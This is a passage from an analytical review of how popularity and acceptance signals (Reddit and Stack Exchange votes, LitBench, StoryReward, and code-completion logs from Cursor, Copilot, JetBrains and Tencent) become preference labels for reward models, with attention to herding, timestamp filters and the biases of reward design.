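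Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016), in *The Myopia of Crowds*, modelled votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities. An answer's position and its share of all the words on the page predicted votes best, and both mattered more as the number of answers grew. The order in which answers were posted mattered little once the model included position. Early answers therefore seem to benefit mostly because they have longer to collect votes and move up the page, rather than because voters prefer early answers.

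Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although the text was usually the same. Askell and colleagues' Stack Exchange labels add a point for acceptance to a score based on votes. Because acceptance also attracts votes, these labels partly count it twice. The study is observational, so it can't fully separate these habits from quality. Long answers, for example, may win both because they fill the screen and because they are more informative.

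### Eight histories of the same songs

A forum thread happens only once, so nobody can check whether the same answer would have won again. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran the same music market in several separate groups and compared the results. The 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. About a fifth of them saw no download counts. The study randomly assigned the others to eight "worlds", and they saw only the counts from their own world. All counts started at zero.

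The researchers used a song's share of downloads among the people who saw no counts as the measure of its quality. They then measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share between two worlds:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{ij} - m_{ik}|$$

Here m_ij is song i's share of the downloads in world j, and eight worlds make 28 pairs. A song with 6% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another differs by four percentage points for that pair. The worlds would differ somewhat by chance even without any influence. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly split the people who saw no counts into two halves, each about as large as one world, and compared the halves in the same way. The worlds differed from each other significantly more than the halves did.

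In the first of two experiments, each person saw the songs in a random order, so download counts could not affect a song's position. The worlds still diverged, which shows that popularity bias can have an effect without visibility bias. The second experiment ordered the songs by downloads, which added visibility bias, and downloads became more unequal and less predictable. But the share of women among the participants also rose from 36% to 74%, and a single column replaced the grid of songs. Although the researchers do not think the change in participants mattered much, the ranking may not explain all of the increase in inequality and unpredictability.

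The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible. A preference pair made from the best and worst songs would usually have had the same label in every world, while the label on two middling songs could easily have been reversed in another world. Songs averaged only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment and 21 in the second, which is within the range of scores in SHP.

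*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The counts may have worked mainly by steering people towards certain songs, without changing their taste. Stoddard cites a reanalysis of the music data by Krumme and colleagues (2012), which found that other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. On the news site, by contrast, votes also changed some readers' judgments.

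### Separating the biases without an experiment

Stoddard's estimates of quality on Reddit and Hacker News, which correlated fairly well with final scores, come from a model that gives each bias its own factor. The expected number of votes for an article in a ten-minute interval is

$$e^{q} \times e^{p} \times e^{\beta_1 \cdot age} \times S^{\beta_2}$$

where q stands for the article's quality, p for its position, age for the hours since submission and S for its current score. If the same article gets fewer votes after slipping down the page, the model can attribute the loss to position rather than quality. The age factor covers news going stale and regular visitors having already seen the article. It doesn't describe the benefit of an early start, which comes from adding up votes over more intervals.

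On Hacker News, adding age raised the share of variation that the model could predict from 51% to 63%, and adding the score raised it only to 65%. This small gain is weak evidence against herding, because score and position rise together and the model may attribute the effect of one to the other. On r/news and r/pics, the full model attributed the effect of position to the score and gave the absurd result that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50. Stoddard removed the score factor for those two communities.

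### When the later comment's lead can be trusted

SHP's creators argued on Hugging Face that a later comment with a higher score must have overcome the earlier one's advantages. This defence covers only the direction of the preference, not the size of the lead. It is a good argument when the earlier comment already has a substantial score, because that comment has had more time, readers see its higher score, and a site that ranks by score places it higher. All three biases then work against the later comment until the scores are equal. Stack Exchange fits this description better than Reddit, whose default order can put the newer comment on top.

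The argument is much weaker when the earlier comment has hardly any votes. If it has none, the later comment has no lead to overcome. A single up-vote puts it ahead, and popularity bias then works in its favour. Muchnik and colleagues did something close to this with artificial up-votes, which raised the final ratings of comments that were no better than the others by 25%. A chance down-vote on the earlier comment can have the same effect. If the Reddit figure of 37% is right, a comment would end with an average score about 1.6 times that of an equally good comment that received an early down-vote.

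The timestamp rule can still reduce the share of wrong labels. In a made-up set of 200 pairs, readers prefer the later comment in 100 and the earlier one in the other 100. Because of the earlier comment's head start, the later comment wins in only 60 of the first hundred. It also wins by luck in 10 of the second hundred. Labels based on scores alone would be wrong in 50 of the 200 pairs, or 25%. The rule keeps only the 70 pairs in which the later comment wins, and 10 of those are wrong, or 14%. It removes the 40 errors caused by the head start but keeps the 10 caused by luck.

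The minimum score ratio of 2 that SHP's creators used in training is higher than both the 1.25 and the 1.6 that a single stray vote would produce on average. But individual threads can differ much more from the average, as the songs did. If people voted independently, chance would matter less as votes accumulated. With herding, later voters partly repeat the early ones, so even a lead of several hundred votes may result from the first few.

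Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman suggest that sites first show answers in random order with the scores hidden, then rank the answers by the resulting votes. Those votes would also make better preference labels, but only the sites can collect them.

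## LitBench: votes on stories from r/WritingPrompts

On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in reply to a prompt, and readers vote on them. SHP left out such fiction, but *LitBench* applies SHP's method to the subreddit. Fein and colleagues at Stanford released *LitBench* as a preprint in July 2025 and published it at the EACL conference in March 2026. It has 43,827 preference pairs for training reward models and another 2,480 for testing reward models and LLM judges.

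### From a thread to a preference pair

Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, so neither has the advantage of a more popular premise. The training stories date from before 2023 and come from an existing collection on Hugging Face. Fein and colleagues found the test stories, all from 2023 or later, through Reddit's search. Because the sets are divided by date, no story can be in both, and the language models under test are less likely to have been trained on the test stories.

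A story needs at least 10 upvotes, since smaller counts are noisy. It must have at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words). One of the published examples answers a prompt that asks for a story of 50 words or fewer, and the 50-word minimum excludes almost every story within that limit.

Two stories can form a pair only if their scores differ by at least 25% of the higher score. If the rejected story has 10 upvotes, the chosen one needs at least 14, because with 13 the gap would be 3/13, or 23%. Under the timestamp rule, the higher-scoring story must also be the later one.

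Suppose a thread has stories from 9:00, 10:00, 11:00 and 13:00, with 60, 12, 15 and 48 upvotes. The 9:00 story has more upvotes than all the later ones, so the timestamp rule excludes its three pairs. The 11:00 story beats the 10:00 story by 15 to 12, but that gap of 20% is too small. In the two remaining pairs, the 13:00 story is chosen over the 10:00 and 11:00 stories, which both had enough upvotes to pass the minimum. As in SHP, the pairs therefore contain no texts that readers disliked or ignored, although a language model may well produce some.

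After these steps, the chosen story was the longer one in 65.25% of pairs. A model could have got almost two thirds of the labels right by always picking the longer story, and a language model trained on its scores would have learned to write longer stories. Fein and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into 100 bins by difference in length, and deleted pairs until the chosen story was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. For example, if 80 chosen stories were about 200 words longer than the rejected ones and 50 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 30 of the 80 pairs. Balancing the whole dataset this way removes at least 30.5% of the pairs.

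The chosen stories may have been longer because readers like longer stories, or because the timestamp rule favours later ones, whose writers had more time. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Spangher and colleagues labelled single r/WritingPrompts stories by score in a larger corpus and found that high-scoring ones were 1.30 times as long on average. If readers do prefer longer stories, the pruning removes some of that real preference along with the bias.

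### Herding and the 25% gap

The minimum gap should remove some labels that luck has decided. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, one artificial up-vote raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Take two equally good stories that would each end with 100 upvotes, and suppose that the later one gets this boost and ends with 125. The gap is 25 out of 125, or 20%, so LitBench leaves the pair out. If luck raises one of two equal scores by a fraction h, the gap is

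$$\frac{(1+h)-1}{1+h} = \frac{h}{1+h}$$

This reaches 25% when h is one third. The filter therefore excludes two equal stories unless luck added more than a third to the later one's score.

The calculation assumes that the stories would otherwise have tied exactly, that luck affected only one of them, and that an effect measured on a news site also holds on r/WritingPrompts. The last assumption is doubtful because stories on r/WritingPrompts are Reddit comments, and in the Reddit experiment an early up-vote on a comment had no significant effect on the average score, while a down-vote cut it by 37%. If the earlier of two equal stories got such a down-vote, it would end with 63 upvotes against 100, and that 37% gap is large enough to keep the pair in the dataset with a label that reflects only the down-vote. The experiment's treatment groups were suspiciously unequal, which makes the 37% uncertain,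 but its setting was much closer to LitBench's than the news site's was.

Even if the 25% is right, it is an average, and the effect on some stories could be much larger. Suppose a lucky vote does nothing for nine stories in ten and raises the tenth's score by 250%, which still averages 25%. If each story is paired with one that would otherwise tie with it at 100, the filter excludes the nine ties and keeps the pair that ends 350 to 100, which was decided only by luck.

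Low scores are a problem even without herding. If people vote independently, the difference between 14 and 10 upvotes is 4, with a standard deviation of about 5 (the square root of 24). For 140 and 100 upvotes, the difference is 40 and the standard deviation is about 15. LitBench treats both pairs alike because they have the same percentage gap, although the first is very weak evidence of a preference. Many of LitBench's rejected stories have scores near the minimum of 10, so many labels may depend on a few votes, unless the chosen stories in those pairs scored far higher.

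### Trained reward models and LLM judges

Fein and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model. One kind, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, scores each story separately. The other, a generative reward model, reads both stories in a pair and outputs a letter to pick the better one. The best model of each kind agreed with about 78% of the test labels.

The LLM judges did worse than the trained models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, agreed with 73% of the labels, DeepSeek-R1 with 71% and GPT-4.1 with 70%. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 58% of the labels as a judge, while the best Bradley-Terry model, a Llama of the same size, reached 78% after training on LitBench. With 2,480 test pairs, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the trained models' lead over Claude.

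The researchers showed the judges each pair in both orders, because LLM judges often favour a story for its position in the pair. They also wrote six prompts and, for each model family, used the one that worked best on 500 training pairs. In three prompts they asked which story was the better piece of writing, and in the other three which would get more upvotes on Reddit. Some judges may therefore have been predicting votes rather than assessing the writing.

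Every judge had to explain its reasoning before its verdict, which may have lowered its accuracy. When Fein and colleagues trained generative reward models to write an explanation first, using GPT-4.1's explanations as examples, accuracy fell to 72%, or 74% at best with larger models. They conclude that explicit reasoning adds noise to judgments of fiction. But GPT-4.1 agreed with only 70% of the labels, so the trained models may have lost accuracy by imitating a weaker judge. The experiment can't distinguish between these two causes, but training on explanations from a judge that predicts the votes well could.

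More recently, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested open reward models and several of its own on LitBench, with scores from 57 to 70%. Its own best model, with 12 billion parameters, reached 69.6% after training on 60,000 examples from many sources, including LitBench's training set. That is lower than the score from training on LitBench alone, which suggests that a general collection with some LitBench pairs is not a substitute, although the models and methods also differed. None of the published models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how well today's large proprietary judges would do.

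Li and colleagues also trained the same 12-billion-parameter model only on human annotators' critiques of chatbot answers. Its accuracy rose from 71.3 to 74.3% on test pairs from the same source as the critiques, but fell from 67.0 to 63.8% on LitBench. Annotators' criticisms of chatbot answers seem to be a poor guide to which stories Reddit's readers upvote.

LitBench scores from different years may not cover exactly the same story pairs. Writers keep the copyright to their stories, so the test set consists of comment identifiers and code that downloads the text from Reddit. If a writer deletes a story, later users can't test on its pairs.

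### What the filters contributed

To check the filters, Fein and colleagues trained three versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one on LitBench and the others on two larger, less filtered sets from the same source. They tested each version on the LitBench test pairs.

| Training pairs | Minimum of 10 upvotes | Timestamp rule | Length pruning | Accuracy levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
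| 395,000 | yes | no | no | about 65% |
| 1.03 million | no | yes | no | about 70% |
| 43,827 (LitBench) | yes | yes | yes | a higher level than the other two |

The set of 1.03 million pairs did better than the set of 395,000 even though it had no upvote minimum. The timestamp rule is therefore probably the main reason for the five-point difference, though the larger number of pairs may also have helped. The effect of length pruning is harder to judge because the 1.03 million pairs lack both the pruning and the upvote minimum. The model trained on those pairs strongly preferred the longer of two stories in most cases, which doesn't help on a test set balanced for length.

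However, as in SHP, the test pairs passed through the same filters as the training pairs, so the timestamp rule would raise test accuracy even if the model only learned to recognise late stories. The model trained on the 395,000 pairs may instead have learned to prefer early stories, which always lose in the test set. The ablation shows that the filters make the training labels consistent with the test labels, but not that they bring either set closer to readers' preferences.

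### What 78% agreement measures

The labels in both sets come from voters on the same subreddit, so the 78% measures how well a model predicts their filtered votes. Some of this accuracy may have little to do with story quality. Fein and colleagues say that an author's existing reputation attracts votes, but none of their filters controls for it. A popular author who wrote both before and after 2023 can be in both sets, and a model may have learned to recognise that author's style.

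However, a perfect score is unrealistic. If a fifth of the labels were random, a model that always picked the story readers preferred would match only about 90% of the labels.

Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on five public benchmarks of writing quality that compare edited drafts, mostly of model-written text. It scored 67% on one and between 47 and 54% on the others, where guessing gives 50%. They point out that choosing between drafts is very different from choosing between whole stories by human authors, but a reward model used to train a language model has to score model-written text.

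A study tested the reward model on such text using crowd workers' judgments instead of Reddit votes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts from LitBench, and the reward model ranked them. Then 46 people in the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time and the lowest-ranked 43.6% of the time. The preprint reported 57% and 41%.

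This is a small margin for a comparison between the best and the worst of 64 stories. If each prompt supplied one pair, the study collected between 400 and 520 judgments. If those were independent, 56.4% would be more than two and a half standard errors above 50%. But people who judge the same pair tend to agree, so the judgments contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If everyone had agreed on every pair, the study would in effect have had 40 results, and 56.4% would be well within the range of chance. The strength of the evidence is somewhere between these two cases.

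The reward model did at least beat an LLM judge. In the preprint, Fein and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's preferences among these stories matched the crowd workers' no better than chance. Training on votes for human stories may therefore have given the reward model information about model-written stories that a general model lacked.

Agreement may have fallen from 78% on Reddit to 56% in the study for several reasons. Crowd workers may want different things from a story than Reddit's voters do. Sixty-four stories from GPT models may be so similar that people have no strong preference between any two, or the reward model may be bad at judging text unlike its training data. Asking the same crowd workers to compare pairs of human stories from LitBench would help test the first explanation. If they agreed with the Reddit votes, their taste could not be the main reason.

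### Twists, jokes and first-person narrators

To find out what Reddit's readers reward, the researchers read 50 pairs. The winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. Another, from the prompt that asked for at most 50 words, describes a singer performing to thunderous applause, who reaches for the shampoo in the last sentence. The losing stories were often dry or confusing, and some introduced too many characters for their length. Some also had grammatical errors or incoherent plots, but this was not typical. The minimum of 10 upvotes probably excludes most badly written stories before pairing.

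Fein and colleagues describe humour as one of the things readers value in the winning stories, but in discussing limitations they list it among the influences on votes beyond a story's "intrinsic merit". Which view is right depends on what the reward model is for. A developer who wants stories that entertain a forum has no reason to remove the preference for humour, but a novelist who wants help with a tragedy would find it annoying. LitBench has a single label per pair, and the label doesn't show whether a story won because it was funny or because it was good in some other way.

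To find patterns across the whole dataset, the researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described the difference between two stories with a few of 32 learned features. A language model then put each feature into words. A simple model using only these features correctly predicted 61.2% of held-out labels. Detailed inner thoughts of the protagonist, self-reference, and witty or darkly humorous dialogue were associated with winning. Sustained first-person narration had the largest weight and was associated with losing. Unpopular prompts can't explain the link with losing, since both stories in a pair answer the same prompt.

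Fein and colleagues take these features as evidence that the labels reflect the quality of the writing and not just popularity. But the autoencoder's input was only the text of the stories, so it could not have revealed any influence of posting times or authors' followings. A feature such as witty dialogue may also be more common in stories by well-known authors, and would then predict votes even if readers were mainly voting for the name.

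### StoryReward: a premise written afterwards

Few websites have many stories that answer the same prompt, so Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, generated shared prompts for existing stories. They collected stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and paired those that shared a genre label or came from the same author's column. GPT-4o read the titles and abstracts of each pair and wrote a premise that could have led to both stories. The more popular story was labelled as preferred. This method produced about 6,000 pairs, which formed part of the training data for a reward model called StoryReward.

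Writing the premise after the stories loses most of the benefit of a shared prompt. If one story is about a ghost in a lighthouse and the other about a ghost in a hospital, the premise has to be vague enough to fit both, perhaps that someone alone at night begins to doubt what they see. Readers may have preferred the second story because they like hospital stories, but the pair would be labelled as if that story were better told. A reward model also can't learn from such pairs to judge how well a story follows its prompt, because GPT-4o wrote the premise to fit both stories.

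It is unclear which measure of popularity decided the labels in *StoryAlign*, because its introduction refers to upvotes but its description of the method refers to the number of readers. If the labels come from the number of readers, they measure exposure, which the timestamp rule was meant to cancel. Someone who gives up after a page would then count as much as someone who loves the story. Xia and colleagues excluded pairs with very low engagement but describe no correction for how long each story had been online. One advantage of pairs from a single author's column over LitBench's is that the author's reputation is the same for both stories.

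Nearly all of StoryReward's roughly 100,000 training pairs come from other methods. In about 30,000, a human wrote the chosen story and a language model altered it to produce the rejected one. Another 10,000 compare a story from a model that had seen the human author's text with one from a model that had not. In the rest, language models wrote both stories, and the label came from an LLM judge or from the assumption that the larger model had written the better one.

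Xia and colleagues tested StoryReward on 1,133 prompts with four stories each, where human annotators had chosen the best story or checked the choice. The better of its two versions picked that story 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o and 25% for guessing. They then replaced the Douban pairs with pairs in which a larger model's story was labeled better than a smaller model's. Accuracy fell to 73.9%, a difference of about a dozen prompts. On the 136 prompts where relevance mattered most, it rose from 69.1% to 75.0%. That rise would be expected if a model learns nothing about following a prompt from the invented premises, but it amounts to only eight prompts.

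In another test, annotators ranked 16 generated stories for each of about 100 premises. The story StoryReward scored highest ranked above the top choice of each of five other reward models in 68 to 75% of cases. This is a much clearer success with human judges than in LitBench's crowd study, though the two studies used different baselines. Data from Douban readers can't explain much of the result, since only about 6% of the training pairs came from readers' behaviour and replacing them made little difference.

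## Cursor: training on the code that developers accept and keep

Unlike a downloaded set of Reddit votes, a code editor's logs record what users were shown as well as how they reacted. Cursor is an editor with built-in language models. Its Tab model predicts the developer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence is high enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the developer can press Tab to accept it. Jain (2025), writing with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov, explains in the post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on these decisions.

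### A reward for acceptance

Sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what a developer will do next, and it is better to show nothing. The reward therefore has to teach the model when to make a suggestion as well as what to suggest. In the simplified version that Cursor gives, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the developer accepts it and −0.25 if the developer rejects it, while showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

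$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The average reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, so the model should show it, but at 10% the average is −0.15 and the model should show nothing. At this threshold, one accepted suggestion makes up for three rejected ones. To set a different threshold t, the reward can be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the threshold, since only their ratio matters.

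Acceptance logs can't tell Cursor what this ratio should be, because they don't record how much an unwanted suggestion bothers a developer. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the developer's time instead. Every suggestion takes time to read, and sometimes the developer also has to wait for it. It saves time only if the developer accepts it, and the saving is the time to write the code by hand minus the time to correct the suggestion. Showing it is therefore worthwhile if

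$$p > \frac{\text{reading time} + \text{waiting time}}{\text{writing time} - \text{correcting time}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to read and 8 to correct, while writing the code by hand takes 20. The threshold is then 3/12, or 25%. If the same suggestion took 6 seconds to read, the threshold would be 50%. Using one threshold for all suggestions is therefore a simplification, but calculating a better one is hard. When Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict reading times from logs, their best model explained only 13% of the variation, so they predicted acceptance instead.

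### Why the data must come from the current model

An editor can also filter a model's suggestions without changing the model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar examined the code of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and found a small model that scored each situation from eleven inputs, such as the programming language and whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions, so they trained it with a policy gradient method.

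Such a method relies on the model choosing its outputs with some randomness. Training makes an output more probable if it earned a positive reward and less probable if it earned a negative one, and the size of the change depends on the size of the reward. When a rejected suggestion becomes less probable, the alternatives become more probable, including showing nothing. The model can therefore learn to show nothing in a situation even though doing so always earns a reward of 0.

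The calculation is correct only for data from the current version of the model being trained. Suppose in some situation the model shows suggestion A 90% of the time and suggestion B 10% of the time, and training on developers' reactions changes this to 20% and 80%. The old log still has nine As for every B, so most of its evidence is about a suggestion the new model seldom makes.

Reweighting could partly fix this, as it does for the search clicks that Joachims and colleagues studied. Each B would count as eight and each A as about a fifth. But the estimate would then depend heavily on a few Bs, and reweighting can't help with suggestions the old model never made.

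Cursor instead gives each new version to its users and collects their reactions to it. According to Jain, releasing a version and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day. If requests arrived evenly, each step would cover 25 to 33 million of them, though many would not lead to a visible suggestion.

### Raising the rate by showing less

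Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures come from the same comparison, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if developers had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Having fewer unwanted suggestions helps developers concentrate, but it doesn't show that Tab writes better code. The post doesn't give the actual acceptance rates, the number of developers or the length of the accepted suggestions.

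An acceptance rate can rise without any change to the model that writes the code. Mozannar and colleagues studied two weeks of logs from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 Copilot suggestions while working in Python and accepted about a fifth. The researchers trained a second model to predict acceptance and calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions that model rated least likely to be accepted. One setting would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions in the test data, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those.

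Out of 1,000 suggestions, 225 of them accepted, this setting would hide 529, including 46 that programmers had accepted. The remaining 471 would include 179 accepted suggestions, a fifth fewer than before, but the acceptance rate would rise from 22.5% to 38%. Mozannar and colleagues put the new rate at 45.6% and call it a likely overestimate. Their formula subtracts only about 10 of the 46 lost acceptances. A more cautious setting hid a quarter of the suggestions and would have lost only about 13 of the 225 acceptances.

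JetBrains, which makes code editors, has tested such filters on live users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that a filter raised the acceptance rate by 33 to 48%, depending on the programming language. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14% across the three languages, but none of these falls was statistically significant, as each group had only 62 to 151 developers. A larger test, with about 3,500 developers, added a second model that decides whether to request a completion at all. The acceptance rate rose by 2.7% and the share of completed code fell by 2.4%, both statistically significant changes. There seems to be a trade-off between acceptance rate and the share of completed code, although it was small in the larger test.

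Cursor's reward is a safer target than the acceptance rate, because a model that maximised the rate would show only the suggestions most likely to be accepted. Under Cursor's reward, showing a suggestion with a 30% chance of acceptance gives a reward 0.05 higher on average than hiding it, so training favours showing it.

### Why short suggestions do well

The simplified reward doesn't depend on a suggestion's length. For example, a one-line suggestion that developers accept 60% of the time would get an average reward of 0.35, while a ten-line suggestion that they accept 30% of the time would get 0.05. The short suggestion's average reward would be seven times as large, even though it would yield an average of only 0.6 accepted lines each time it was shown, compared with 3 for the long one.

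Cursor says the reward it uses also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code to suggest more changes, but it has not published the formula. Multiplying the reward by the number of lines would put the ten-line suggestion ahead, with 0.5 against 0.35, but it would also encourage padding. A version of the same code padded to 20 lines would earn 0.6, even if acceptance dropped to 28%.

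Longer suggestions are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each line independently has a 90% chance of being correct, all ten lines of a suggestion will be correct only about 35% of the time. A model can therefore get more acceptances by offering the same code one line at a time, although the developer then has to make ten decisions instead of one.

Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a model trained on acceptances would favour fragments. They took correct solutions to 164 short Python problems and cut each one off at every possible length. A model trained on the Copilot logs then picked the version it predicted a programmer would be most likely to accept, which ideally would have been the full solution. When the model was given only the problem description, its picks were spread almost evenly over all lengths. When it was also given the first one to three lines of the solution,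 it picked no more than a fifth of the full length for over 60 problems, and a single token (a word or part of a word) for at least 40.

The experiment shows a bias in the model but not how programmers would have reacted, because none of them saw the fragments. The bias may come partly from Copilot, since the model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, many of which may have been short. Still, ranking candidates by predicted acceptance is an obvious way to use such logs, and in this experiment it often picked a useless fragment over a complete and correct answer.

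### Ignored, hidden and deleted suggestions

In the Microsoft logs, a suggestion counts as rejected if the developer keeps typing, and de Moor and colleagues likewise count ignored completions as negatives in training. To measure frustration in their evaluation, however, they count only explicit cancellations, such as pressing the escape key or clicking elsewhere, because a developer who just keeps typing may not have minded the suggestion.

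Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labeled each moment with one of twelve states, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. Knowing the state raised the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62% to 84%, though the programmers already knew whether they had accepted each suggestion when they chose the labels, which may have inflated the gain. A model given only the code and the programmer's recent actions still predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.63, compared with about 0.8 for a model also given the suggestion. A model can therefore get more reward by learning when programmers are receptive, without learning to write better code. Learning this is useful in an editor, but it makes acceptance a less reliable label for code quality.

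The editor's design also affects the labels. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by Microsoft's coding teams, preventing ignored suggestions from reappearing reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%, although the model stayed the same. Logs from before and after such a change to the editor are not comparable, because the same code would have received more negative labels before it.

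Many completions never get a label. At JetBrains, only 31% of generated completions reach the screen, largely because developers have often typed something else by the time a completion is ready. Developers accept 31% of the completions they see, or fewer than one in ten of those generated. A filter hides more completions, so the remaining labels cover only those it let through. To train a new filter, JetBrains has to turn off the old one for some users, which makes their experience noticeably worse and keeps the training set small.

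Cursor's reward has a similar gap. Showing nothing earns 0, whether or not the developer would have welcomed a suggestion. If the Tab model has wrongly learned to show nothing in some situation, only an occasional random suggestion there can produce the evidence to correct it.

Finally, developers sometimes accept a suggestion and then delete it. De Moor and colleagues note that developers often accept code first and check it later. Microsoft's teams therefore also count how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. These counts capture code that a developer soon removes after reading it more carefully, but they miss bugs found the next day.

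Microsoft uses these counts to compare models, while the training reward comes from an LLM judge. Its teams also replay past situations in which developers had accepted or rejected a suggestion, and measure how often a new model makes no suggestion in each group. Making no suggestion where developers had accepted one is a warning sign that an acceptance rate would not show.

### Training on the code that remains

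*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trains a completion model directly on the code that developers leave in place. When the editor requests a completion, it records the text before and after the cursor. The developer then fills the gap by accepting suggestions, correcting them or writing everything by hand. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats whatever is in the gap as the correct completion. Because this may be much more than one suggestion should contain, a language model cuts it down to the next logical unit. The completion model is then trained to produce that code from the recorded text.

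This avoids several problems with acceptance. A developer who ignores a suggestion and types something better supplies a correct answer, where an acceptance log would record only a rejection. The system can also learn from situations in which it showed nothing. But deciding when to suggest nothing is still difficult. With 50,000 training examples, a ratio of one empty answer to ten non-empty ones worked best, and with more empty answers the model made too few suggestions.

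Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7 to 35.7%. The share of code the model wrote also rose, from 35.2 to 38.3%, so fewer suggestions alone can't explain the higher acceptance rate, whereas they could with the JetBrains filters. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, and developers' habits or projects may also have changed in that time. Among external users, the acceptance rate was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with the new one.

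Developers don't always like the code they keep. Dong and colleagues warn that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack to meet a deadline. They filter out syntax errors, passwords and malicious patterns, but a clumsy workaround that runs would pass these checks. They also point out that over days or weeks, as the code goes through other changes, it becomes hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the final version.

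### Two completions at once

An editor can show a developer two suggestions at once to find out which one they prefer. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with a free extension for the VS Code editor that displays completions from two different models, one above the other. Developers press Tab to accept the top one, press Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keep typing if they want neither. They use the extension for their own work and get free access to the models instead of payment. These are still found labels, but each comes from a developer who had both options on screen.

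In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, fewer than three for every thousand of the more than 4.5 million suggestions the extension had served. Votes were rare partly because the extension waits until both completions are ready, and the longer this takes, the less likely developers are to choose either. The researchers cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by picking faster pairs of models more often.

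Developers chose the top completion 86% of the time, although the order was random. If they took the top one regardless of quality in some votes and the better one in the rest, and the better one was on top half the time, they would have taken the top one regardless in 72% of votes. Half of those votes would match their real preference by chance, so about 64% of all labels would be right. Developers may have read the top completion first and accepted it if it was good enough, as they would with a single suggestion. They took a median of 6 seconds to choose the top completion and 9 to choose the bottom one, which suggests that they weren't choosing purely out of habit.

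Because the order is random, no model gains from this bias on average, although the differences between models will look smaller than they are. Someone training on the votes could keep only those for the bottom completion, as the timestamp rule keeps only the pairs in which the later comment won. On the assumptions above, all of these labels would be right. This filter would not favour traits that are common in one position, because positions are random, unlike the posting times of comments. But it would leave only about 1,600 votes, which is very few for training a reward model.

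The votes were more useful for ranking models. Chi and colleagues' ranking of ten models had a rank correlation of 0.62 with a ranking based on people's choices between chatbot answers to coding questions, but no higher than 0.1 with any of three automatic coding benchmarks. Ten models are too few for precise correlations, but the gap suggests that developers working in their own projects value things the benchmarks don't test. GitHub Copilot is not in the ranking because outsiders had no separate access to its model. Lack of access also makes it hard for outsiders to test Cursor's claims about Tab.

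### Composer and edits that last

Tab's suggestions are short, and developers accept or reject them within seconds. Composer, another Cursor model, is a coding agent that takes a request such as "fix this bug", reads files, runs commands and changes code in several places. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards in these sessions for correct and concise code, extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for behaviour such as leaving its own to-do lists unfinished.

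A simulation can copy the developer's computer fairly well, but simulating the developer is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on the reactions of real users. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with it, and turns the reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

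This is unusual for coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the field's use of user feedback as still mostly passive and offline, meaning that agent developers extract it from old logs for a later round of training.

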